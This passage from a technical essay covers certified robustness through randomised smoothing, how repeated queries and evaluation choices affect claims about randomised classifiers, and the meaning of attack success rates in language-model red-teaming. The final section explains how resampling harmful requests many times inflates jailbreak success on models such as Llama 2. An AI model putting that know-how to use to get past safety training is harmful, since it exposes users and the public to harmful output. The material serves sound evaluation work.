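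This bound applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within a distance of 5.7 from the original and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, it misclassifies about 1% of noisy copies, and most of the copies lie close to an error. But the original is 5.7 away from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance given by the formula. For the original image, the formula is exact only when the boundary is flat, as in the linear example.

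The inequality therefore refutes claims about images that are already noisy. If the classifier misreads 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at most about 0.4% of the copies have no error within a distance of 0.5. This can matter for a vehicle, because its camera adds sensor noise before the image reaches the classifier.

For original images, the evidence is empirical. Ford and colleagues took several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, found the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of a test image, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most results were close to the linear formula, but individual images can be far from it. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, from which the formula predicts that error at a distance of 0.25. A targeted attack found one at 0.19,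 but an untargeted attack found a different wrong label at 0.024.

An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits departs from the formula in the other direction. Its accuracy under random noise at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network, although it withstands small L<sub>∞</sub> changes much better. Given its error rate, the formula puts a typical image about 0.23 from an error. But a perturbation of that length can't change any pixel by more than 0.23, and the network was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

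Noise tests are still a useful check on a defence because they don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't distort their results. Ford and colleagues tested six published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a developer reports a large gain in worst-case robustness but none under noise, an assessor has good reason to suspect masking, although the digit network shows that this suspicion can be wrong.

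### Why a low error rate proves nothing in return

The isoperimetric inequality gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, but not a lower bound. Suppose a network reads a stop-sign image correctly but misreads every other image within an L<sub>2</sub> distance of 1, and is right everywhere else. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 produces an image that close to the original with a probability below one in 10<sup>1,600</sup>. In practice, noise tests would never find an error, yet an attacker could succeed with almost any small change.

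Real networks don't have such a perfect trap, but the example shows why no error rate under noise, however low, guarantees a safe radius for an ordinary network. Perfect accuracy on unperturbed images doesn't guarantee one either. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a result that even classifiers with zero test error have adversarial examples, purely because of the geometry of the problem.

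### Changing the classifier

The trap is harmless to a classifier that ignores the exact image and votes over noisy copies of it. This is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g that returns the label f is most likely to give under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}[f(x+\varepsilon)=c].$$

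In the trap example, g correctly classifies both the sign and the images inside the trap, because almost all of the noisy copies fall outside the trap.

A probability can now support a worst-case claim because the system adds its noise after the attacker has chosen the perturbation δ. The attacker can move the centre of the noise from x to x + δ but can't choose the noise itself. The proof works out how much damage that move can do:

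1. Let p be the probability that f reads a noisy copy of x as "stop". Assume the worst about f, namely that its errors lie wherever the move raises the probability most.
2. The ratio of the moved noise's density to the original density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, the worst set of errors is therefore a half-space in that direction.
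3. A half-space with probability 1 − p begins at a distance σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p) from x. Moving the centre towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves "stop" with a probability of at least Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. "Stop" keeps its majority as long as that probability exceeds one half, which is true whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 when p is 0.9 and 0.58 when p is 0.99. In the linear example the formula gives 0.5, which is the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from p alone.

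The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The proof does not rule out an adversarial example for the base classifier f 0.01 away from x. If a manufacturer certifies g but runs f once per image to save computing time, the certificate does not cover what the vehicle does.

The certified region is also an L<sub>2</sub> ball, which fits some threat models badly. The usual L<sub>∞</sub> limit allows each of 3,072 numbers to change by up to 8/255, and an L<sub>2</sub> ball needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every such change.

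### How many draws a radius takes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They draw 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new copies to count how often f gives that label. From the count they compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p. The bound exceeds p with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001. If the bound is above one half, it replaces p in the formula for R. Otherwise the procedure abstains and the image gets no certificate.

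In the best case all n draws agree. The bound is then the p for which n agreeing draws would have probability α:

$$\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) \approx 3.81\,\sigma.$$

This is the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, with 6.9 in place of 3 because α is 0.1% rather than 5%. No image can get a larger radius from 100,000 draws, even if f gives the same label to every input. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 draws that all get the same label, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

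Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show the limit. The table gives the share of test images that g classifies correctly with at least the stated certified radius. Its second column lists 3.81σ.

| σ | Largest possible radius | Accuracy without attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
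| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Most of the zeros come from the number of draws and are no evidence of adversarial examples. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. (The paper's summary table credits σ = 0.5 with the 19% at a radius of 2.0. That is above the limit of 1.91, and the detailed results show that the figure belongs to σ = 1.)

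A report that gives certified accuracy should also give ordinary accuracy. As *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, a classifier that always gives the same answer is certifiable at every radius. One that always answers "stop" would have perfect certified accuracy on a test set of only stop signs.

### What α covers

The 0.1% is an upper limit on the probability that the random draws for one image produce a false certificate, not the probability that an attack succeeds. No perturbation inside the radius changes g's answer if the certificate is true, but some perturbation there may change it every time if the certificate is false. The limit applies to a single run, so an evaluator who runs the procedure ten times and keeps the largest radius raises it to about 1%.

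*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a method with deterministic certificates, argues that even a rate of false certificates below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes significantly more draws. The first point is weaker than it looks, because α can be made much smaller with little loss of radius. With the same 100,000 draws, lowering α to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, and 300,000 draws restore it. Deterministic certificates can also be false, because of the rounding errors and software bugs described earlier, and they give no probability of such failures.

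The objection about computing time is stronger. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor, while a prediction from 100 draws took 0.15 seconds. A system can therefore vote on each new image far more easily than it can certify one. If it only votes while in use, its certified accuracy on a test set supports a claim about how often images of that kind are robust, but doesn't certify the particular sign in front of the vehicle.

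A smoothed classifier can also abstain when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force abstentions within the certified radius. Suppose p is 0.99, which gives a radius of 2.33σ. A perturbation of length 2σ can cut the share of votes for "stop" to 63%, and with 100 draws the classifier would then abstain about three times in four. If the vehicle needs an answer, the claim should use a smaller radius within which a clear majority is guaranteed. By step 3 of the proof, "stop" keeps at least 80% of the votes up to 1.48σ. Attackers who query a smoothed model repeatedly raise further problems, because each answer depends on new draws.

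### From one image to a test set

With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, as many as ten false certificates would be unsurprising. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a correction. If Y of m images receive a correct label and a sufficient radius, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{Y}{m}-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right).$$

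With ρ = 0.001, the correction lowers the ImageNet result from 49% of 500 images to 48.0%, and the CIFAR-10 result from 61% of 10,000 images to 60.8%. Extending the claim to new images requires a larger allowance for error, because the choice of 500 test images alone adds an uncertainty of about ±4.4 points.

A claim that every certificate in the set is true needs a smaller α for each image. The chance of at least one false certificate is at most the sum of the individual chances, so an α of 10<sup>−7</sup> keeps the total to at most 0.1% for 10,000 images. The largest possible radius is then 3.60σ.

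### Cheaper and tighter estimates

Fewer draws often give an adequate radius. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) reports the average radius for Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25. It was 0.385 with 10,000 draws, 0.319 with 1,000 and 0.203 with 100. If an assurance case needs only a radius of 0.2, 100,000 draws are unnecessary for most images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the analysis to models that take both images and text.

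As with the 3/n rule, an evaluator has to fix the number of draws in advance. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) removes this restriction with confidence sequences, which give a bound after every draw and keep the chance that any of them is wrong below α. One version updates the bound only when the number of draws reaches a power of two, 2<sup>k</sup>, and allows an error probability of α/(k(k+1)) each time. These probabilities total at most α however long the test runs. The evaluator can stop as soon as the image clearly passes or fails at the required radius.

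Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is more cautious than necessary because a count can take only n + 1 values. His version adds a random number to smooth out the steps, and he proves that no valid interval is tighter. When all 100,000 draws agree, the radius typically rises only from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ. But for the same draws, about one run in 42 would give more than 4σ because of the random number alone. The guarantee is valid on average over runs, but an assessor may reasonably object to a radius that depends on that number.

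A different gain comes from bounding the runner-up label separately. If p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities of the top two labels, the radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With σ = 1, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.45 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.15, this gives 0.46, while the simpler formula gives no certificate because p<sub>A</sub> is below one half. However, the evaluator now has to bound several probabilities at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, show that earlier papers, including Voráček's, divided α incorrectly between these bounds. Giving each of the two labels α/2 isn't enough, because the draws also determine which label looks like the runner-up. Dividing α by the number of labels is safe, but with ImageNet's 1,000 labels it makes the bounds looser than necessary, so Delattre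 and colleagues group the rare labels and divide by the number of groups.

They also derive a larger radius for base classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant. That radius is guaranteed only if the constant is a proved upper bound, not a sampled estimate like CLEVER's.

### Where certified accuracy stands

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so f can be a whole pipeline. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a 552-million-parameter diffusion model to remove the noise from ImageNet images and a 305-million-parameter classifier to label them. It also varies σ between images, which lets one system do well at both small and large radii. Varying σ requires care because the proof assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ, and the certificate would not hold if an attacker could change σ.

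*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at an L<sub>1</sub> radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0. The L<sub>1</sub> norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to an input. The best earlier method in the paper's comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%, and certification is now nearly ten times as fast. The method is faster because it passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, whereas Cohen and colleagues sample the network itself. Their theorem holds for any base classifier because it relies on p alone. If p comes from an approximation, the radius is guaranteed for the real network only if there is also a bound on the approximation's error. An assessor should ask for that bound before comparing 76.1% with 29.2%.

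## How should a robustness claim be stated for a randomised classifier?

A smoothed classifier adds new noise for each query, so it can label the same image "stop" on one query and "speed limit 50" on the next. Robust accuracy counts each image as either right or wrong under attack, so it cannot represent an image that the classifier gets right nine times in ten. Anyone who reports robust accuracy for a randomised classifier has to decide what counts as an error, and that decision alone can change an image's error rate from 0% to 100%.

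### Four error rates for the same image

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) defines a randomised classifier as a function that gives each input a probability distribution over labels. The system answers with one label drawn from that distribution. Let f(x′; r) be the answer to the altered image x′ when the random draw is r. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that the idea of a fixed set of adversarial examples no longer applies, because the classifier can be right about x′ for some draws and wrong for others.

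At least four quantities could take its place. In the formulas, y is the correct label and x′ ranges over the perturbation set.

| Error rate | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fixed perturbation | $e^* = \max_{x'} \Pr_r[f(x';r)\ne y]$ | 10% |
| Perturbation chosen after the draw | $\Pr_r[\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } f(x';r)\ne y]$ | 100% |
| At least one error in N queries | $1-(1-e^*)^N$ | 99.5% for N = 50 |
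| Majority vote | $\max_{x'} I\{\arg\max_c \Pr_r[f(x';r)=c]\ne y\}$ | 0% |

In the example, the system holds ten networks and picks one at random for each query. For one image of a stop sign, each network has a single adversarial example, which fools none of the others. An attacker who has to choose a perturbation before the draw succeeds one time in ten, while one who can see which network the system picked always succeeds. A vote of all ten networks is never wrong, because no perturbation changes more than one vote.

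The first two rows differ only in whether the attacker chooses before or after the draw, much as the order of "for every attacker" and "the probability over keys" mattered for ciphers. The value in the first row can never exceed the value in the second. The vote can be less safe than a single answer. If some perturbation produces the same wrong label on 60% of draws, a single answer is still right 40% of the time, but the vote is always wrong.

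A fleet owner might instead prefer the measure in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which is the chance that one attack fools at least a given share of n installations, each with its own random seed. If the factory installed one of the ten networks at random in each of 10,000 vehicles, an adversarial image that fools one of the ten would fool about 1,000 vehicles and have practically no chance of fooling half.

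### What repetition does

Suppose the classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability p, and each query uses an independent random draw. The probability that it labels the image correctly on all N queries is then p<sup>N</sup>. At p = 0.99, this is 90% for ten queries, 37% for 100 queries, and about 0.004% for 1,000 queries. The same formula applies to language models that sample their answers independently.

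To keep the chance of any error in N queries below α, the error probability per query must be below about α/N. A 1% limit over 1,000 queries therefore requires an error probability below about one in 100,000 per query. Showing this for a single altered image takes about 300,000 draws without an error, by the 3/n rule.

The average of p over a test set isn't enough to predict how much repeated queries reduce robust accuracy. Suppose classifier A has p = 0.9 on every image, while classifier B has p = 1 on 90% of images and p = 0 on the rest. Both have a robust accuracy of 90% for one query. After 50 queries, A's has fallen to 0.5%, while B's is still 90%. A report therefore needs the distribution of p across images as well as its mean.

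Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this effect the Nag Factor, after children who ask for something until they get it. Their attacker needs only one misclassification, can query the classifier with little effort, and resubmits the same input. To test randomised smoothing, they ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the base classifier, split the answers into groups and took a vote in each group. The share of images classified correctly on every attempt fell as the number of attempts rose, even with 100 copies per vote. It fell below the accuracy of a version that reuses the same noise for every answer, which repetition can't affect. The images had no adversarial perturbations, so the loss came from repetition alone.

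Voting protects most images but not those where the vote is close. With two labels, if each copy is correct with probability 0.9, a majority vote of 100 copies is almost never wrong. If that probability is 0.55, the vote fails about 18% of the time, counting ties as failures, so resubmitting the image a few times is usually enough to make it fail.

Lucas and colleagues write that p<sup>N</sup> is guaranteed to be no higher than the accuracy with fixed noise. This is true on average but not for every image. If the fixed noise causes an error on an image, the classifier gets that image wrong every time, whereas with new noise it might usually be right. Fixing the noise replaces occasional errors on many images with permanent errors on a few. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence that makes it harder to copy a model from its answers, makes this trade. Its perturbations depend only on the input, so an attacker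 learns nothing new by repeating a query, but the same inputs always get wrong answers. If the noise depends on the exact image, an attacker may be able to get new noise by changing one pixel slightly.

For a road sign, repetition takes no effort from the attacker. A camera that takes 30 frames a second and sees a sign for three seconds produces 90 queries. If p is 0.99 and the draws are independent, all 90 answers are right only 40% of the time. Whether one wrong answer matters depends on how the vehicle combines the answers.

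### Does fixing the noise cost robustness?

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible, because they think it contributes little to the robustness of the defences they tested. For smoothing, the PGD attack did about equally well against fixed and changing noise once each vote used five or more noisy copies of the input. They acknowledge that the certificate no longer holds when the attacker knows the fixed noise, since the attacker then has to fool the classifier only under those particular noise patterns.

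Lucas and colleagues' results for DiffPure are less clear. DiffPure adds noise to an incoming image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's perturbation. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Under PGD, robust accuracy was 88% with new noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when the system alternated between two fixed patterns. With three patterns, the system was as robust as with new noise each time. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising.

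A simpler explanation is that the attack could handle only one pattern at a time. If an attacker tunes a perturbation to one of two patterns and ignores the other, the classifier is right on 67% of images half the time and on at most 100% the other half, which averages to at most 83.5%. With three patterns the limit is 89%. The measured figures of 83% and 88% are close to what an attacker would achieve by ignoring the other patterns. That attacker could also bring the two-pattern system back down to 67% by submitting each image twice.

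Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, conclude the opposite, that purification depends mainly on its randomness. They tested a similar defence that adds noise both before and during denoising. Against an attacker who knew the model, robust accuracy was 47.27% if the attacker knew none of the noise, 45.41% if they knew only the initial noise, 35.25% if they knew only the noise added during denoising, and 16.80% if they knew all of it. The first and last figures correspond to the first two rows of the table above, and a claim could use either. The 16.80% figure is relevant if an attacker can learn the seed of the system's random-number generator, which Liu and colleagues consider realistic.

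### Why a mixture can beat any single classifier

Game theory gives a reason to keep the randomness. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) includes a small example with three inputs on a line. Half of the data is at 0 and is labelled "minus". A quarter is at −1 and a quarter at 1, both labelled "plus". The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels inputs "plus" only below −½, and another only above ½.

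Each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attacker and on all of it with one. For instance, the first classifier already misclassifies the input at 1, and the attacker causes the remaining errors by moving 0 to −1 and −1 to 0. Suppose the system instead flips a coin to choose a classifier for each answer. The attacker can still move −1 and 1 to 0, where both classifiers output "minus". But the attacker can only move an input at 0 left or right, and each move fools only one of the two classifiers. The error rate is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

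This advantage disappears quickly if the attacker can repeat the query. An input moved from 0 survives N queries with probability 2<sup>−N</sup>, so the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 2^{-(N+1)},$$

which is 75% for one query and 99.95% for ten. If the attacker sees the coin before moving the input, it is 100% straight away.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, prove more generally that for any deterministic classifier, there is a mixture of two classifiers with a strictly lower worst-case error, after subtracting a penalty λ for each input the attacker alters. The mixture uses the original classifier with probability α, and otherwise a second one that best withstands the strongest attack on the first. The proof requires α to be above 1 − λ, so an attack that fools only the second classifier succeeds with a probability below λ, which is too low to justify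 the penalty. Attacks on the first classifier are still worthwhile, but some of them now fail.

The theorem therefore depends on the cost. Without it, Meunier and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that the best randomised classifier is never worse than the best deterministic one and is sometimes better. They also prove that once the defender can randomise, the attacker gains nothing overall by moving second, so the two sides of the earlier inequality about who moves first are equal.

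These results don't contradict those of Lucas and colleagues, who assume different rules for the attacker. In the game-theoretic papers, the attacker knows the mixture but not which classifier will be drawn from it, and the score is the average error of a single answer. Lucas and colleagues let the attacker try again, and they count one success as a win. The game-theoretic rules suit a passport gate that calls a guard after the first failed attempt, but not a sticker on a public road, which every passing vehicle's camera photographs many times.

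Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture on CIFAR-10, with a weight of 0.8 on an adversarially trained network and 0.2 on a second network trained on attacks against the first. They report 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. But if the first network is as robust as the one tested alone, an attacker who ignores the second network reduces accuracy to at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%, so the attack in the experiment can't have been the strongest available. Under the same assumption, an attacker who submits each image three times and needs only one error reduces accuracy to at most 42.5%, which removes essentially the whole gain. A majority vote would also remove it, because the vote would always follow the first network.

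Randomness can also help by disrupting the search for a perturbation. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds noise to a network's internal features, which makes its answers less useful to attackers who can only query it. Attackers can average five or ten answers at each step to cancel the noise, but with a fixed number of queries they can then take only a fifth or a tenth as many steps. Averaging weakened the defence but did not remove its benefit. The defence also reduced clean accuracy to some extent.

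### How evaluations go wrong

An attack that follows the gradient for one draw may fail against the next. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain this geometrically. If a linear classifier's boundary shifts between the attack and the prediction, so that the attack points at an angle to the shortest route across the boundary, the perturbation must be 1/cos(angle) times as long, which is twice as long at 60 degrees. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over many draws at each step of the attack. More draws reduce the typical angle, though not to zero.

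The gradient also has to be accurate. Purification can involve a hundred denoising steps, and storing them all to compute a gradient takes a lot of memory, so many evaluators have used approximations. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the process with fewer steps and computed the gradient of the shorter process directly. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, calculated the full gradient by saving the intermediate images and recomputing each step when needed. The table shows how much the attack matters for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an L<sub>∞</sub> limit of 8/255. The studies used different samples of 510 to 1,024 images.

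| Source | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, older gradient approximation | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, shortened process | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, 1 draw per step | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws per step | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 48.93% |
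| Du and colleagues | PGD with adaptive steps, 20 draws per step, full gradient | 45.69% |

Another purification defence, based on an energy model, did far worse. Its robust accuracy was 49.80% when the attack used an approximate gradient and 6.08% when it used the full gradient.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing the randomness and attacking again. An attack that still fails probably isn't working properly. The 67% that Lucas and colleagues measured with fixed noise looks like a sign of this problem, since Liu and colleagues got a similar defence down to 16.80%.

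AutoAttack's gradient attacks have a further problem, because they were designed for networks that always give the same answer. They save a perturbed image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once, but a randomised classifier may have made that error by chance. Suppose an image has a 2% chance of an error at each of 100 attack steps. The attack will record a success 87% of the time, although the classifier would get the saved image right 98% of the time if it were submitted again. Counting recorded successes estimates the chance of at least one error in 100 queries, so it understates robustness for a single query. Saving an image after one chance error can also overstate robustness, because the attack may never reach a perturbation that works reliably. When Du and colleagues retested the images from an earlier attack on DiffPure with new noise, robust accuracy was 55.49%, compared with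 the 46.88% originally reported.

Retesting each image only once gives a noisy result. On the same 60 adversarial images, Du and colleagues got 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% in three trials, a standard deviation of 5.36 points. When they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications per image, the standard deviation fell to 1.67 points. (The choice of only 60 images adds another ±12.6 points, which neither figure includes.)

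However, averaging the outputs also changes what the test measures, because a classifier that averages 50 purifications is a different system from one that purifies once. In Du and colleagues' results for DiffPure, averaging raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33%. It raised robust accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65% under an L<sub>2</sub> attack, but lowered it from 45.69% to 42.75% under the L<sub>∞</sub> attack in the table. If the deployed system purifies each image once, evaluators should classify 50 purified copies of each image separately and average the 50 right-or-wrong results, which reduces the noise without changing what the test measures.

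### A model claim

A claim about a randomised classifier has to name the source of the randomness, what the attacker can see of it, whether they can repeat a query and how often, and how the system turns several draws into one answer. For the sign classifier, it could read:

> For each listed image, under any perturbation with an L<sub>2</sub> size of up to 0.44, the classifier has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing on one query and at most a 1% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 queries. For each answer, the classifier adds new Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) to 100 copies of the image and outputs the label that gets more than half of the votes. If no label does, that counts as a failure. The noise comes from a cryptographic random-number generator whose state the attacker cannot read or reset. The attacker knows the model, the noise distribution and all earlier answers.

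The smoothing proof can support this for any image whose noisy copies the classifier labels "stop" at least 99% of the time, because at least 71% of copies then still get that label at a distance of 0.44. When 71% of copies get the right label, a vote over 100 copies fails less than once in 100,000 queries. The 99% has to be a lower confidence bound, and the claim should state its confidence level.

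Changing any one of the conditions can invalidate the numbers. If the vehicle used a single noisy copy instead of a vote, the chance of an error could be as high as 29% per query. If the generator restarted from the same seed every morning, an attacker with an identical vehicle could work out the noise in advance.

The query limit is the hardest condition to meet on a road. At 90 frames per vehicle, a sticker on one sign would use up 1,000 queries after about 11 vehicles. The manufacturer would need either a much smaller error probability per query or a claim about each vehicle's final reading of the sign, with a stated rule for combining the frames. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, reject an input when too few of 100 draws agree. They warn that a fast-moving car can't safely reject inputs very often, so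 a claim based on such a rule needs a limit on rejections as well as on errors.

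## What does an attack success rate over many attempts measure?

Language models pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so repeated queries affect them as they affect a randomised classifier. Evaluators test a model with a list of harmful requests, each of which is one attack goal. An attack turns each request into one or more prompts, the model answers, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether the answer is harmful. The evaluators report an attack success rate, which is easy to mistake for the probability that an attack works.

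There is no standard way to compute an attack success rate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines it as the share of all inputs that produce a harmful response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates are usually shares of goals, and that a goal often counts as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. The two definitions give the same rate when each goal gets one attempt, but they can give very different rates when each goal gets a hundred.

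### One attempt, or any success in k attempts

Imagine two chat systems that both fail on 1% of single attempts. In the uniform system, every harmful request has a 1% chance of success each time someone sends it. In the concentrated system, 1% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per request, 63% of requests have succeeded at least once on the uniform system (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), compared with 1% on the concentrated one. The table adds a system between the two.

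| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% on a tenth of requests, 0 on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100% on a hundredth of requests, 0 on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Let q<sub>i</sub> be the probability that one attempt at request i succeeds. With N requests and k independent attempts at each, the expected rate is

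$$\text{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-q_i)^k\right].$$

This is 1 minus the earlier worst-per-image formula for repeated attack runs. For k = 1, ASR<sub>k</sub> is an average probability. As k grows, it approaches the share of requests that can succeed at all, which is a worst-case quantity like robust accuracy. The share of requests that withstand k attempts, 1 − ASR<sub>k</sub>, is the security function of Littlewood and colleagues, with effort measured in attempts.

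This worst case covers only the prompts that the attack might generate, and a different attack might succeed on its first attempt. A useful claim also has to specify the number of attempts, because a model that can sample any token gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the rate could approach 100% for every such model if attempts were unlimited.

If the average of the q<sub>i</sub> is q̄, the rate after k attempts can be anywhere from q̄, as in the concentrated system, to 1 − (1 − q̄)<sup>k</sup>, as in the uniform system. As with randomised classifiers, predicting what a persistent attacker will achieve requires knowing the distribution of q<sub>i</sub> across requests, because the same mean is compatible with any rate from 1% to 63%. The mean is enough for a claim about users who each try once. If 10,000 people each send one request drawn at random from the list, either system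 will give about 100 harmful answers.

Evaluators can see the distribution only if they repeat requests. Sending a thousand different requests once each would produce about ten successes on either system. Sending a hundred requests ten times each would also produce about ten, but they would be spread over nine or ten requests on the uniform system and would typically all come from one request on the concentrated system. Srivastava and colleagues suggest averaging several runs because the rate from a single session may not be reproducible. Averaging makes the mean more precise but doesn't distinguish the two systems.

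### Rates that estimate different quantities

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand, which is defined by a criterion for a harmful answer, a distribution of goals, the conditions (such as the attacker's information and resources), and a rule for combining attempts. Comparing two rates makes sense only if their estimands are worth comparing and each rate measures its own estimand accurately. They liken comparing mismatched estimands to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

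Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established one. For the new attack, they generated 392 responses per request (eight under each of 49 settings of the model), used a scoring model to select the most promising response, and judged that one. For the established attack, they generated a single response. The two success rates can't show which attack is better, because a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time.

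Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the study with 49 responses per request under every setting. One setting was the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The average success rate for one response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but fewer requests had practically no chance, so the model became less like the concentrated system and more like the uniform one.

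This makes simply repeating a request a strong baseline. In a 2024 comparison, Chu and colleagues allowed 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per request but sent each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best attack in the earlier comparison had succeeded on 88% of requests, and most of the others on less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

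Evaluators who try several attacks must also choose which success rate to report. Suppose three attacks succeed on 30, 30 and 20 of 100 requests, with no overlap. The average attack succeeds on about 27% of requests, the best attack on 30%, and at least one attack on 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the term "Top-1" for both the best attack's rate and the rate for at least one attack. The 30% is also biased upward if the evaluators used the same requests to pick the best attack, just as a model's test score is if they use the test images to pick the best training seed.

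### Judge errors

The judge can also be wrong. If t is the true success rate, h the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, the expected reported rate for one attempt is

$$h\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

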